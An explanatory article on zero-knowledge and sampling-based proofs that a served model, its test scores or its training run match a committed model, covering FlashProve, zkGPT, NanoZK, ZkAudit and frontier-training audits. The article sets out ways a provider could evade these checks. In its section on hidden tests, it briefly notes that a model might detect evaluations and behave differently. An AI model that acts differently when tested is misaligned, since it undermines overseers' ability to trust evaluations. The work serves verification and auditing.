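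The commitment stops the company from changing models between replies, but the company could have committed to the cheap model from the start. Someone has to connect c to a model the customer cares about. An outside evaluator could do this by publishing the commitment of the model it tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which model version is running as feasible and commercially useful, because test results may not apply to a modified version.

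The input x is everything the model reads. In a chat service, this usually includes the company's own instructions, placed before the customer's question. The company has to reveal these instructions, or commit to them and treat them as part of the witness. Otherwise, it could add an instruction to recommend a sponsor's product and still prove that it ran the right model honestly.

### A transformer as constraints

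Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into **tokens**, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and then a small neural network called an MLP processes each token separately. At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. This calculation is called a **forward pass**. The model writes a reply by picking a token, adding it to the text and running another forward pass.

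Most of a model's arithmetic is in matrix products. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) counts over 100 million multiplications in a forward pass of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and estimates that a single circuit for the whole pass would need over a billion constraints. The compiler first quantises the weights and intermediate values. If they are integers between −127 and 127, a sum of 4,096 products is at most about 66 million in size, so it can't wrap around in a field of about two billion elements. Sum-check can then prove a whole matrix product without a separate constraint for each multiplication. The circuit then divides the results back down to the original scale.

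The other operations don't reduce to multiplication and addition. Attention, for example, uses a function called softmax to turn scores into shares that add up to 1. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. For the scores 1 and 0, the powers are about 2.72 and 1, so the shares are about 73% and 27%.

With a scale of 100, the scores become 100 and 0, and a lookup table gives 272 and 100 for their powers. The total is 372. For the first share, the prover supplies the quotient 73 and the remainder 44, and the circuit checks that

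100 × 272 = 73 × 372 + 44

and that 44 is between 0 and 371. The second share comes out as 26, with remainder 328. The shares add up to 99 instead of 100 because the circuit rounds down.

Real systems use finer scales. Wang's tables have 65,536 rows, and the one for the exponential covers inputs from −8 to 8 in steps of about 0.00024. Other tables handle the curved functions inside the MLP and the reciprocal square roots that transformers use to keep their numbers in range. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, changed by less than 0.0001 in all six combinations of model and dataset that Wang tested. The errors grew from layer to layer, but more slowly than the number of layers. These results suggest that lookup tables needn't make a model noticeably worse, though Wang's largest test model had only about a billion parameters.

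### Joining the layers

A single proof for the whole model uses a lot of memory. Sanjaya and colleagues measured zkGPT, a system that proves runs of GPT-2. When the text grew from 64 to 256 tokens, peak memory rose from 240.5 GB to 532.4 GB. Adding processor cores stopped helping beyond 16 threads, because the threads were waiting for data from memory.

zkComposer instead divides the run into parts, such as one for each of GPT-2's 12 layers, and proves each part separately. This creates a new way to cheat. A company could prove that layer 6 turned its input into some list of numbers, then prove layer 7 on a different list. Both proofs would be valid, but together they wouldn't show that the model produced the output. To prevent this, the prover commits once to the numbers that pass between two layers, and both proofs must use that commitment. The prover first makes all the boundary commitments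 in order, and can then make the proofs at the same time on different processors.

The verifier queries each boundary commitment in two proofs, so the commitment needs enough random masking for both. The architecture determines how many values each commitment reveals, so the prover knows in advance how much masking to add.

Dividing the work by layer made proofs for GPT-2 up to 4.83 times faster than zkGPT's, and dividing the text as well raised the maximum speedup to 6.84 times. A prover with little memory can make the partial proofs one after another. Doing so cut peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1.

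NanoZK joins its layers with a chain of hashes. Each link is a hash of the previous link, a commitment to the layer's output, and the layer's number. The prover computes these hashes outside the circuit, which saves about 25,000 constraints per hash. Each layer's proof shows that its hidden values match the commitment in the chain.

Many of these systems, including zkGPT, use GKR. Because of the attack by Khovratovich and colleagues, a customer should insist on a known architecture rather than one the company designed specially for the proof.

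### Rounding and random choices

The model in the proof usually differs slightly from the model that customers use. Companies serve models in floating-point arithmetic, where the order of additions can affect the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many other customers' requests it is processing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that hosted models can therefore give different answers to the same question even when they always choose the token with the highest score.

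Integer sums don't depend on the order of addition, which is convenient for a proof, but the integer model's scores differ slightly from the served model's. Both models usually choose the same token anyway, but when two tokens are nearly tied, the served model may choose "large" and the integer model "big". The rest of the two replies can then diverge, because each new token depends on the ones before it. In that case, even an honest company couldn't prove that the integer model produced the served reply.

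The company can avoid the problem by serving the integer model itself. Otherwise, customers have to tolerate some mismatches, and an attacker who changes only a few tokens could go undetected.

Most chat services draw each token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. The statement must therefore also include the random seed as an input, and the company must not be free to choose it. Otherwise, if the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing "guilty" at a particular point, a company that wants this word can compute the scores once, try about 1,000 seeds and use one that works in a valid proof. Both parties should contribute to the seed, as with the noise for private statistics.

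A proof doesn't need a seed if it covers only runs that use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

### Progress before FlashProve

The systems from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. Wang reports that ZKML took about an hour on an ordinary processor for a model the size of GPT-2. zkLLM used a GPU and handled much larger models. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM took 986 seconds to make the commitments for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass.

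*DiFR* also repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens, plus 23 days for the commitments. This comes from multiplying both times by 2,000, which seems far too pessimistic. The company needs to commit to the weights only once, because they don't change between tokens. One proof can also cover the whole reply, because a single forward pass over the finished text gives the scores at every position, and the proof can use them to check that each token was the right choice.

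Times per token are hard to compare for other reasons too. *DiFR* gives about 2,646 seconds per token for a later general-purpose compiler on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a preprint that gives 150 seconds per token on one processor core for a slightly larger model, but the preprint doesn't describe how its authors ran the test.

Sanjaya and colleagues timed a model run and its zkGPT proof on the same machine. The run, on 64 tokens, took 94.55 milliseconds. With 192 cores, the proof took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. If zkComposer's best speedup applied here, the proof would still take over 200 times as long as the run.

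NanoZK's figures for GPT-2 are partly projections. Wang proved complete layers on a CPU up to a width of 128 numbers per token, and one layer of that width took 94 seconds. GPT-2 has a width of 768. Wang estimates 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or about 14 minutes for all 12 layers one after another. The full proof would be about 83 KB. NanoZK uses elliptic curves, so unlike the hash-based systems, it wouldn't be safe from a large quantum computer.

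Provers also began to cover all the tokens a model generates for a prompt, as in the system presented in *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026).

### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, including Chiesa, Fenzi and Weissenberg, whose work on Reed–Solomon codes came up earlier. FlashProve proves runs of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters and public weights. The model is a convenient test case for a system meant to hide weights that aren't public.

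The company first encodes the weights and commits to them. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that this takes about 39 minutes and that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. At FlashProve's normal speed, one GPU would take more than four years to make that many proofs. The limit presumably exists because every proof reveals a few masked values computed from the weights, and the masking eventually runs out. A customer downloads about 6.5 MB once for the commitment and then one proof for each request.

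When a customer wants a proof, the company replays the recorded request and writes down the trace, including the matrix products, rounding and nonlinear functions. Llama 4 Maverick is a **mixture-of-experts** model, which means that in many of its layers, each token goes through only a few of a large number of alternative networks, called experts. Each of these layers has 128 experts to choose from, plus one that every token uses (孙, 2026, *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*). A small part of the model, the router, scores the 128 experts and sends the token to one of them.

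About 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters are active for each token, and FlashProve's work grows with the number of active parameters, not the total. The proof must also verify the router's choice of experts. Otherwise, a company could steer the reply by sending tokens to the wrong experts, even if each expert used the committed weights. The proof hides which experts ran, because that information could reveal something about the weights.

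The public weights, compressed to 4 bits each, take 232 GB, but the H100 GPU used in the tests has 80 GB of memory, so FlashProve keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and passes them to the GPU a section at a time. It also proves several requests together so they can share the random checks on the weight commitment. One request takes about 58 seconds alone, while a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds per request. A batch of 64 is slightly faster per request, but Razzaq notes that the performance guide calls it unreliable on an 80 GB card.

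The proof system is hash-based and aims for 128 bits of security. 杨 (2026) writes in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* that each proof involves about 2,000 runs of sum-check.

The only earlier proof for the same model came from an open-source system called VerInf. 孙 gives figures for both.

| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for proving | one DGX Spark | one H100 and 24 CPU cores |
| Tokens processed | 1,000 | 1,024 |
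| Time to prove | 14.3 hours | 58 s alone, 9.3 s in a batch of 24 |
| Proof size | 93.6 GB | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check | 17.7 hours on 20 cores | 17 s on 24 threads |

Some of the speedup in proving that 杨 reports, about 5,500 times, is due to hardware, since a DGX Spark is a small desktop computer and an H100 is a data-centre GPU. The proof size, which doesn't depend on the hardware, fell by a factor of about 5,000.

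Taking 17 seconds to check a proof is slow compared with the zkSNARKs described earlier, but most customers couldn't run a 400-billion-parameter model at all. Checking takes 21 seconds on one thread, so using 24 threads barely speeds it up. An evaluator with 10,000 proofs should do better to check 24 at once, one on each thread. If memory allows, this would take about two and a half hours instead of 47. The proofs would still total 188 GB.

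### What "110 tokens a second" counts

In FlashProve's main test, each request has a window of 1,024 tokens, and the proof checks only one output token, the one right after the prompt. The headline speed of about 110 tokens per second counts every token in the window, nearly all of which belong to the prompt. A batch of 24 requests gives only 24 checked output tokens in 223 seconds.

This understates the system's performance, because the forward pass computes scores at every position anyway. The team also tested checking every token of the reply, and 孙 reports no measurable difference in proving time. In that test, FlashProve proved about 39.1 reply tokens per second. If the batch took the same 223 seconds, each reply was about 360 tokens long. The 39.1 figure is more useful to a customer who wants to know how quickly FlashProve can prove replies, though it would change with prompt length.

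Prompt and reply together can't exceed the window of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. That is enough for many questions, but not for a long document or most of the work that models now do as agents. The tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its highest-scoring token, so they don't cover the random sampling that most chat services use.

FlashProve converts the 4-bit weights into an integer model, so the rounding problem described above applies. 孙 lists differences in arithmetic among the system's limitations. A reply honestly computed in floating point may have no valid proof, so a missing proof is weak evidence of cheating.

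Proving also takes a lot of GPU time. The team compared proving with vLLM, a popular program for serving models, which ran the same model in an 8-bit format on eight H100s. For each request, a batched proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM needs to process the prompt, and about 94 times as much when vLLM is at its heaviest tested load. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes Anthropic's description of the project as "intermediate progress".

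A company can reduce the computation needed by proving only some replies. If an auditor picked 1% of them at random after the company had recorded them all, proving would take a bit less GPU time than processing the prompts did. Checking 100 randomly chosen replies would almost certainly expose a company that swapped models for 5% of its replies, but would probably miss a single altered reply.

FlashProve makes its proofs after the reply has gone out, so that customers don't have to wait for them. But if an attacker has tampered with the server, a customer may already have run malicious code from the reply by the time the check fails, and nobody can take back a secret the reply leaked.

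Anthropic also suggests uses for regulators, such as checking that a company serves only approved models or that it was using its chips to answer questions. The proofs can show that certain runs happened, but they can't rule out other activity, such as training another model on chips the company didn't mention.

In August 2026, before FlashProve came out, a company called Attestable announced that it had made these proofs practical. noze reports that Attestable's system has a window of about 16,000 tokens, some 16 times as long as FlashProve's, and that it also uses integers for matrix products. Attestable calls both limits temporary. It measured its speeds on one H100 and labels them alpha results, so they don't show how a finished system would perform.

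### What FlashProve's Lean proofs guarantee

Claude, Anthropic's model, did much of the work on FlashProve. According to 杨, this included writing code, running tests and drafting a 114-page protocol paper. That much cryptography is hard to verify by reading, so the project also includes machine-checked proofs in Lean, which make up 95.2% of the repository, or nearly 400 MB.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lean proofs that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. There are also two verifiers. One is written in Lean, which guarantees that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. It is slow, so customers would normally use the other, which is written in C++. The two gave the same answer on every test proof.

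This rules out many of the mistakes described in earlier sections, such as a missing check in the protocol, but only if the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, which the team doesn't promise. Agreement on the test proofs is useful evidence about the C++ verifier, but it can't rule out a forgery that only the C++ verifier accepts. A cautious auditor could also run a few proofs through the Lean verifier.

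Someone also has to read the theorem, because Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that the definitions describe Llama 4 Maverick. If a definition left out a step of the router, for example, the theorem could be true and still allow the wrong expert. The repository includes an interactive tool to help people read the statements. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which is about pure mathematics, warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and notes that Lean itself recently had a soundness bug.

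The program that makes the proofs has not been formally verified. This doesn't weaken soundness, because the verifier never trusts the prover's software, which a cheating company would replace with its own. But secrecy does depend on the program. If it chose its random masks badly, the proofs could leak information about the weights and still pass verification. The zero-knowledge theorem covers only a prover that follows the protocol, so the company with secret weights has more reason than its customers to audit the program.

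### Cheaper checks when the weights are public

If the weights are public, the proof doesn't have to hide them, which makes much faster methods possible. In *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), not to be confused with Meta's model of the same name, the server computes the matrix products as usual, and the customer's computer checks them and does the rest of the computation.

For example, suppose a matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The customer sends the vector (5, 6), and the server replies with (17, 39). The customer picks a random number, say 3, and adds 3 times the second row to the first, which gives (10, 14). If the reply is right, then, mod 97,

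10 × 5 + 14 × 6 = 134 = 37 and 17 + 3 × 39 = 134 = 37.

If the server had sent 40 instead of 39, the second result would have been 40. Any wrong reply passes for at most one of the 97 possible random numbers.

When a matrix has thousands of rows, combining them all takes as much work as computing the product itself. Merbaum and colleagues avoid this by encoding the rows in advance with an error-correcting code, so that an error in one entry of the reply affects many positions and the customer needs to check only a few random ones. Anyone can verify the encoding because the matrix and the code are both public. The server can also compute the combined rows during a request, since the customer can check them by the same method.

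In the tests, a laptop with no separate GPU produced 7 to 15 checked tokens per second from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, and a desktop with a 16 GB GPU produced 24 to 33. Rounding to integers changed the model's perplexity by 0.2%. The server does almost no extra work, whereas FlashProve needs almost a minute of GPU time to prove a single token. But the customer's computer has to take part in every request, and the tests used a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The method also can't keep a company's weights secret.

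Maverick has a second mode that hides the question from the server. The customer adds a random mask to each vector and removes its effect from the result. Every matrix product then needs a separate exchange of messages, so this mode suits machines in the same data centre better than a customer at home. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) also combines privacy with checking. Its protocol lets a customer use the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 with 179 MB of local storage, instead of the 140 GB needed to run it.

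Someone who has the weights and enough hardware can also rerun the request with the same seed. It is hard to tell rounding differences from the effects of a swapped model, but *DiFR* proposes a way to do so. An outside evaluator under a secrecy agreement could use such a check on a private model, but customers would have to trust the evaluator.

### Cheaper checks when the weights are secret

When the weights are secret, a company could commit to every intermediate value of a run in a Merkle tree. The verifier then follows a few random paths from the output back to the input, and the company opens only the values along them. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The method relies on the observation that neural networks which behave differently also have different intermediate values in many places, so a random path is likely to reach a value that reveals a swapped model.

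A single check may have only a modest chance of catching a swapped model. If that chance is one in ten, 50 checks have a 99.5% chance of catching a company that always swaps, because 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.5%. Repeated checking seems good enough for a commercial service that would lose customers or pay a penalty if caught. It is less suitable for one high-stakes answer, because a company that cheats only on that answer escapes nine times out of ten. Each check also reveals a little about the weights through the values it opens.

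Wang suggests a similar shortcut for NanoZK, in which an auditor with limited time checks only the layers whose errors would affect the output most. Checking half the layers of GPT-2 this way covers 64.7% of the model's total sensitivity to errors, compared with 54.3% for a random half. But the ranking of layers is predictable, so a company that knows the rule can cheat in the unchecked layers, and full soundness still requires checking every layer.

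Methods that hide customers' questions from a company can also help to catch it swapping in a different model. If the company can't read the questions, it can't tell tests from real requests, so it can't run the right model only for the tests. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) presents two protocols based on this link between privacy and verification. One of them was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method of the time on a forward pass of Llama-2-7B. The paper says that the protocols' guarantees aren't identical to those of a zero-knowledge proof. It claims that the protocols resist many kinds of attack, which is weaker than claiming soundness against every feasible attack.

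That test used SIGMA, a method in which two parties compute on secret data that neither can see. Each party holds one random-looking share of every number. For example, 45 could be split into 80 and 62, because 80 + 62 = 142, which equals 45 mod 97. Either share alone reveals nothing about the number. A customer who relies on two servers in this way has to trust that their operators won't pool their shares, and couldn't detect it if they did.

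Trusted hardware probably adds the least overhead in everyday use. Some processors and GPUs have a protected area that can sign a report of the program and data loaded into it. The chip runs the model at close to its normal speed, with floating point, random sampling and long inputs, and signs the result. The customer has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's physical security instead of a mathematical argument. Merbaum and colleagues caution that the guarantees of such hardware may not always hold in practice. An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could sign reports for any model, and they would look the same as genuine ones.

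## Proving claims about a model's training data and test results

A proof of inference covers a single reply. Someone deciding whether to buy or approve a model wants to know how well it answers many questions, and perhaps which data its developer trained it on. If the weights and data are secret, outsiders usually have to trust the developer's claims about both.

### A test score as constraints

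A claim about a test score looks like this:

*I know weights W and a random string r that match the published commitment c, and the model with weights W answers at least 900 of these 1,000 public questions correctly.*

The circuit contains the constraints for 1,000 runs of the model, all with the same committed weights. Suppose the model's answer to question i is aᵢ and the correct answer is kᵢ. The prover supplies a mark eᵢ for each question, and the circuit checks that

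eᵢ × (eᵢ − 1) = 0 and eᵢ × (aᵢ − kᵢ) = 0,

and that e₁ + … + e₁₀₀₀ − 900 is between 0 and 100. These equations make every mark 0 or 1 and allow a 1 only for a correct answer. A prover could mark a correct answer 0, but this would only lower its own score.

This works well for multiple-choice questions. If the test involves writing code, the circuit also has to run that code. To grade essays, the prover would need a second model, and the verifier would have to trust that model's grades.

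*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to demonstrate evaluation proofs for many types of model. Their tool, ezkl, turns a model in a standard file format into a circuit. It makes one proof for each test item, and every proof includes the same hash of the model's weights.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Size of the proving key |
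|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 29,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB |
| Small transformer (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB |

At that speed, proving nanoGPT's answers to 1,000 questions would take 32 days, even if each answer were a single token.

FlashProve is much faster. It processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU for a model with 400 billion parameters, so 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens would take about 2.6 hours. This estimate extrapolates from batches of 24 requests and assumes that each question and its answer fit within 1,024 tokens, which they won't if the model reasons at length before it answers.

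### Public and hidden questions

With a public test, anyone can check that the questions are sensible and the answer key is right. But the developer may have trained the model on those questions, and if the model has memorised all 1,000 answers, the developer can produce a valid proof of a perfect score. This problem, called **contamination**, can be accidental, because people copy public tests across the web, where developers collect training text.

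An evaluator can keep test questions out of a model's training data by writing them after the developer has committed to the weights. Once the questions are public, though, the developer's next model may be trained on them, so each new model needs a new test.

The developer could still commit to 20 versions of the model and publish only the best result. A score of 90% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about one percentage point. If 20 equally good models made independent mistakes, the best of them would score nearly two points too high by luck. To prevent this, the evaluator can require the developer to enter only one version or to publish every result.

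The evaluator could also keep the questions secret and publish only a hash of the test. South and colleagues suggest that a regulator or company could run such a test as a standard, and that a developer could show improvement by proving the scores of successive models on the same hidden questions. But the hash doesn't show how hard the questions are. A developer that wrote its own hidden test could repeat a trivial question, such as 1 + 1, a thousand times, so the verifier has to trust whoever wrote the test.

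A hidden test is also hard to keep from the developer, because the prover has to know the whole witness, which here includes both the weights and the questions. If the developer makes the proof, the evaluator has to show it the questions first. The earlier commitment stops the developer from changing the model being tested, but the developer could train its next model on those questions. To keep the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer, the two sides would need trusted hardware or a method for computing on data split between them.

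Even new questions may give a misleading score if the model can detect that it is being tested. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and behave differently on the road. A committed model could also behave differently during tests without any change to its weights. Test questions that look like ordinary use make this harder.

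### Fairness and robustness

A model can score well overall and still do poorly on one group. Suppose a face-recognition model gets 891 of 900 photos right for one group and 59 of 100 for another. Its developer can prove that the model is 95% accurate, since it gets 950 of 1,000 photos right, even though it gets 41% of the smaller group's photos wrong.

If the developer publishes a proof for every photo, anyone who knows which photos belong to which group can find the gap between the groups. But a competitor could use the published answers to train a copy of the model. South and colleagues also describe a circuit that checks all the individual proofs and reveals only the overall score. This protects the model better but also hides the gap.

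The developer should therefore prove a statement about the gap itself, such as "the accuracy for the larger group is at most five percentage points higher". If the model gets a photos right in the larger group and b in the smaller, the circuit can check this without division:

100a − 900b ≤ 4,500.

Here the left side is 89,100 − 53,100 = 36,000, so the model fails. A model that passed would have a small gap on these 1,000 photos with these group labels, but it could still have a larger gap on other photos or make a more harmful kind of mistake for one group.

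The proof a robustness claim needs also depends on the claim's exact wording. Proving "The model gives each of these 1,000 images the same answer as its 50 altered versions" takes 51,000 runs, and the proof doesn't cover any other alteration. "No change of up to 1% in any pixel alters the answer" is a universal claim, so it needs a different kind of witness.

One option is to compute with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose each input to the neuron with weights 3 and −2 and bias 1 can be anything from 4 to 5. The sum is smallest when the inputs are 4 and 5, which gives 3, and largest when they are 5 and 4, which gives 8, so the output is positive for every allowed input. A circuit can do the same calculation with hidden weights, layer by layer, and check that the correct answer always has the highest score.

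In a deep network, the ranges are often too wide. For example, if a later layer subtracted the neuron's output from itself, the result would always be 0, but the method would give a range from −5 to 5. So a model can be robust even if its developer can't prove it this way. The guarantee also covers only the specified changes, and a limit on how much each pixel can change usually excludes a rotated photo.

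### Proving each training step

A **proof of training** shows that committed weights came from running a stated training procedure on committed data, which test results don't show. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a random seed. The procedure specifies the model's architecture, the number of steps and the learning rate.

In each step, the model makes predictions for a small batch of examples. The training program measures the error, calculates how each weight affects it (the **gradient**), and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. Suppose a model has a single weight w = 3 and predicts w × x. For an example with x = 2 and a correct answer of 10, it predicts 6, which is 4 too low. The gradient of the squared error is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. If the program subtracts 0.1 times the gradient from the weight, the new weight is 3 + 1.6 = 4.6, and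 the prediction improves to 9.2.

The circuit checks this arithmetic. It also checks that the example is in the committed dataset, that the seed selected it for this step, and that the next step starts from 4.6. The seed matters because a developer who could choose the order of the examples might use that order to influence the result. Recursion can then combine the proofs for all the steps into one.

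Training is much harder to prove than inference. Each matrix product in the forward pass requires two more to compute gradients, and a run can have many thousands of steps. The weights also change at every step, so the prover can't reuse one commitment to them the way FlashProve does.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) credits Garg and colleagues with formulating the idea of zero-knowledge proofs of training in 2023. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the running times of early systems. For a model with 1,000 parameters, Garg's protocol took about an hour to commit to the weights and ten minutes to prove the training. A later system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds per training step for an image network with 10 million parameters, so a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

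*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies fine-tuning with small add-ons as the natural place to start, because the large original model stays fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds a policy on which data the developer may use, including quotas. A valid proof then rules out forbidden examples, skipped or reordered updates, and changes to the training settings.

### ZkAudit

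Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, designed ZkAudit, which lets a developer prove how a model was trained and then answer questions about its data and weights. The developer first publishes commitments to the data and final weights, with proofs of the training steps. Later, someone can propose any function of the data and weights, and the developer either returns the result with another proof or refuses, for example if the function would output the whole dataset.

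Training needs careful rounding, because many updates are tiny. ZkAudit rounds a/c to the nearest whole number b with the constraint

2a + c = 2c × b + r,

where r is between 0 and 2c − 1. For 17/10, this gives 34 + 10 = 20 × 2 + 4, so b = 2, whereas rounding down would give 1. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried rounding down in one small image model, its accuracy fell from 70.4% to 59.1%.

They tested several audits on a film recommender and a collection of 1,020 flower photos.

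| Audit | Cost |
|---|---|
| How highly does the recommender rank a given film (within 5 percentage points)? | $0.42 |
| The same question, within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Are all the training photos sufficiently different from a rightsholder's picture? | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change if the training had been different? | $8,456 |

The last audit costs the most because the developer has to prove training twice. Proving one training step on a single image took up to 328 seconds, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran the full training but only estimated the cost of proving all of it.

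The copyright audit compares features that a program extracts from each picture, so its result depends on how well that program recognises copies. The audit also covers only the committed data. If training starts from a public model, as ZkAudit allows, the audit doesn't show which pictures that model was trained on.

### Proofs that leave out the training

A proof can take much less computation if it doesn't cover the training steps, but then it proves less. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes a system for showing that a language model's answer came from a model trained on an approved dataset, such as a hospital's records. On a laptop, a proof for 32 layers took 1.45 seconds.

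In ZKPROV, an authority signs a description of the dataset that includes a commitment to its contents. The developer fine-tunes a model and commits to the difference between the new weights and the old ones. The proof shows that

- the authority signed the committed description,
- the committed differences are the new weights minus the old ones,
- the developer correctly multiplied those differences by numbers derived from a hash and added up the results, and
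- a hash links the question and answer to the description.

None of these conditions requires the developer to have trained on the dataset. Suppose training on the hospital's records changes two weights by 2 and 5, and the numbers from the hash are 3 and 4. The sum is 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26. If the developer trains on other data and the weights change by 7 and 1, the sum is 7 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 25, and the proof is still valid. The conditions also don't require running the model, so the answer may not have come from it.

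Namazi and colleagues prove a soundness theorem, but its definition of a forged proof covers only cases where the authority never signed the description. ZKPROV therefore shows that the developer has a signed description of an approved dataset, but it doesn't show that the developer used the dataset.

The zkLLMPoT system proves a model's test result, although its name includes "proof of training." The auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next token. The auditor chooses the test text only after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer then proves the committed model's score on that text. Liang and colleagues say that the proof doesn't cover the gradients or the updates. It doesn't cover the training data either.

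For a single text of 512 tokens, their proving times range from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Each figure is a sum of separate timings, some of them interpolated, for the main operations in a forward pass, using made-up numbers in place of real weights and text. Committing to the weights takes about another half hour for the largest model, but the developer only has to do it once.

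This audit is still useful because the computation it requires doesn't depend on the length of the training run, and the auditor can use it to compare groups or look for memorised text. If a model predicts a passage from an unpublished novel unusually well, the passage was probably in its training data. But a poor prediction doesn't prove that the novel was absent. A good score also doesn't show who trained the model, since a developer could pass the same test with weights it had bought or stolen.

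### The dispute over frontier training

Claims about frontier models, the most capable of their time, are the hardest to prove. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of about 10²⁵ training operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, and a future treaty might limit training similarly. Regulators currently rely on developers to report how many operations they used.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) challenged two earlier analyses. Yonadav Shavit wrote in 2023 that zero-knowledge proofs couldn't efficiently handle long runs of updates to models with billions of parameters. Mauricio Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that proving a run would take about 500,000 times as much work as training, or $50 trillion for a $100 million run. They also warned that the proof would reveal the model's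 architecture.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reply that these problems come from the usual approach, which converts the model to integers and proves the whole computation. They propose checking samples of the real computation instead.

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of a private description of the procedure, together with Merkle roots of the data and starting weights.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes the results in a chain.
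3. A device that the auditor installs on the network hashes the traffic between machines, which makes it harder to invent records of a run that never happened.
4. After the developer can no longer change the records, the auditor reveals a random seed that selects steps, layers and individual numbers to check.
5. The developer reruns the selected parts and uses a zkVM to prove that the values match the published hashes and that the arithmetic is right.

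The zkVM has precompiles for the GPU's floating-point formats. A rerun must therefore give the same bits as the original, so the developer has to keep the order of additions fixed. In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, fixing the order slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%.

Floating-point rounding also rules out the usual shortcut for checking matrix products, because combining rows changes the order of additions. Instead, for most of the products, the auditor picks 4,605 random entries from each, and the zkVM checks every one. If 1% of the entries in a product are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

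Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer's costs would rise by 2–10% for a $100 million training run of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The auditor's checks would cost about $326,000.

### Where the savings come from

These figures contradict the earlier analyses less than they seem to, because the proposal doesn't prove the whole run. Under its own assumptions, doing so would cost roughly ten billion times as much as the training: the run takes about 1.9 × 10²⁵ multiplications, each followed by an addition, each pair needs about 90 constraints, and a GPU that costs $2 an hour proves a million constraints a second. Baker and colleagues' estimate is therefore far too low for floating-point arithmetic.

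A complete proof takes less computation with integers, because sum-check works on them. FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as a fast ordinary system needs to process the same prompt. At that ratio, proving a $100 million training run would cost about $7 billion, which is still impractical, and nobody has shown that training can reach that ratio. Developers would also have to train with integers, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model trained entirely that way.

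Sampling is good at catching widespread cheating. If 1% of the steps are false and the auditor checks 1,000 steps thoroughly, the chance of missing every false step is about 0.004%. But if only one step in 100,000 is false, the auditor has about a 1% chance of checking it. One false step could be enough, because a developer could secretly train better weights elsewhere, swap them in during that step, and continue honestly from there. A small check at every step that no weight has moved too far should make this harder, but the proposal's budget doesn't include one.

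The $326,000 plan includes only ten complete steps. At about $14,000 per step, a more thorough check of 1,000 steps would cost $14 million. The $14,000 estimate is for a batch of 2,048 tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a run of this size spread over 100,000 steps would process about 150 million tokens per step. The auditor would also have to sample the tokens within each step, or pay more.

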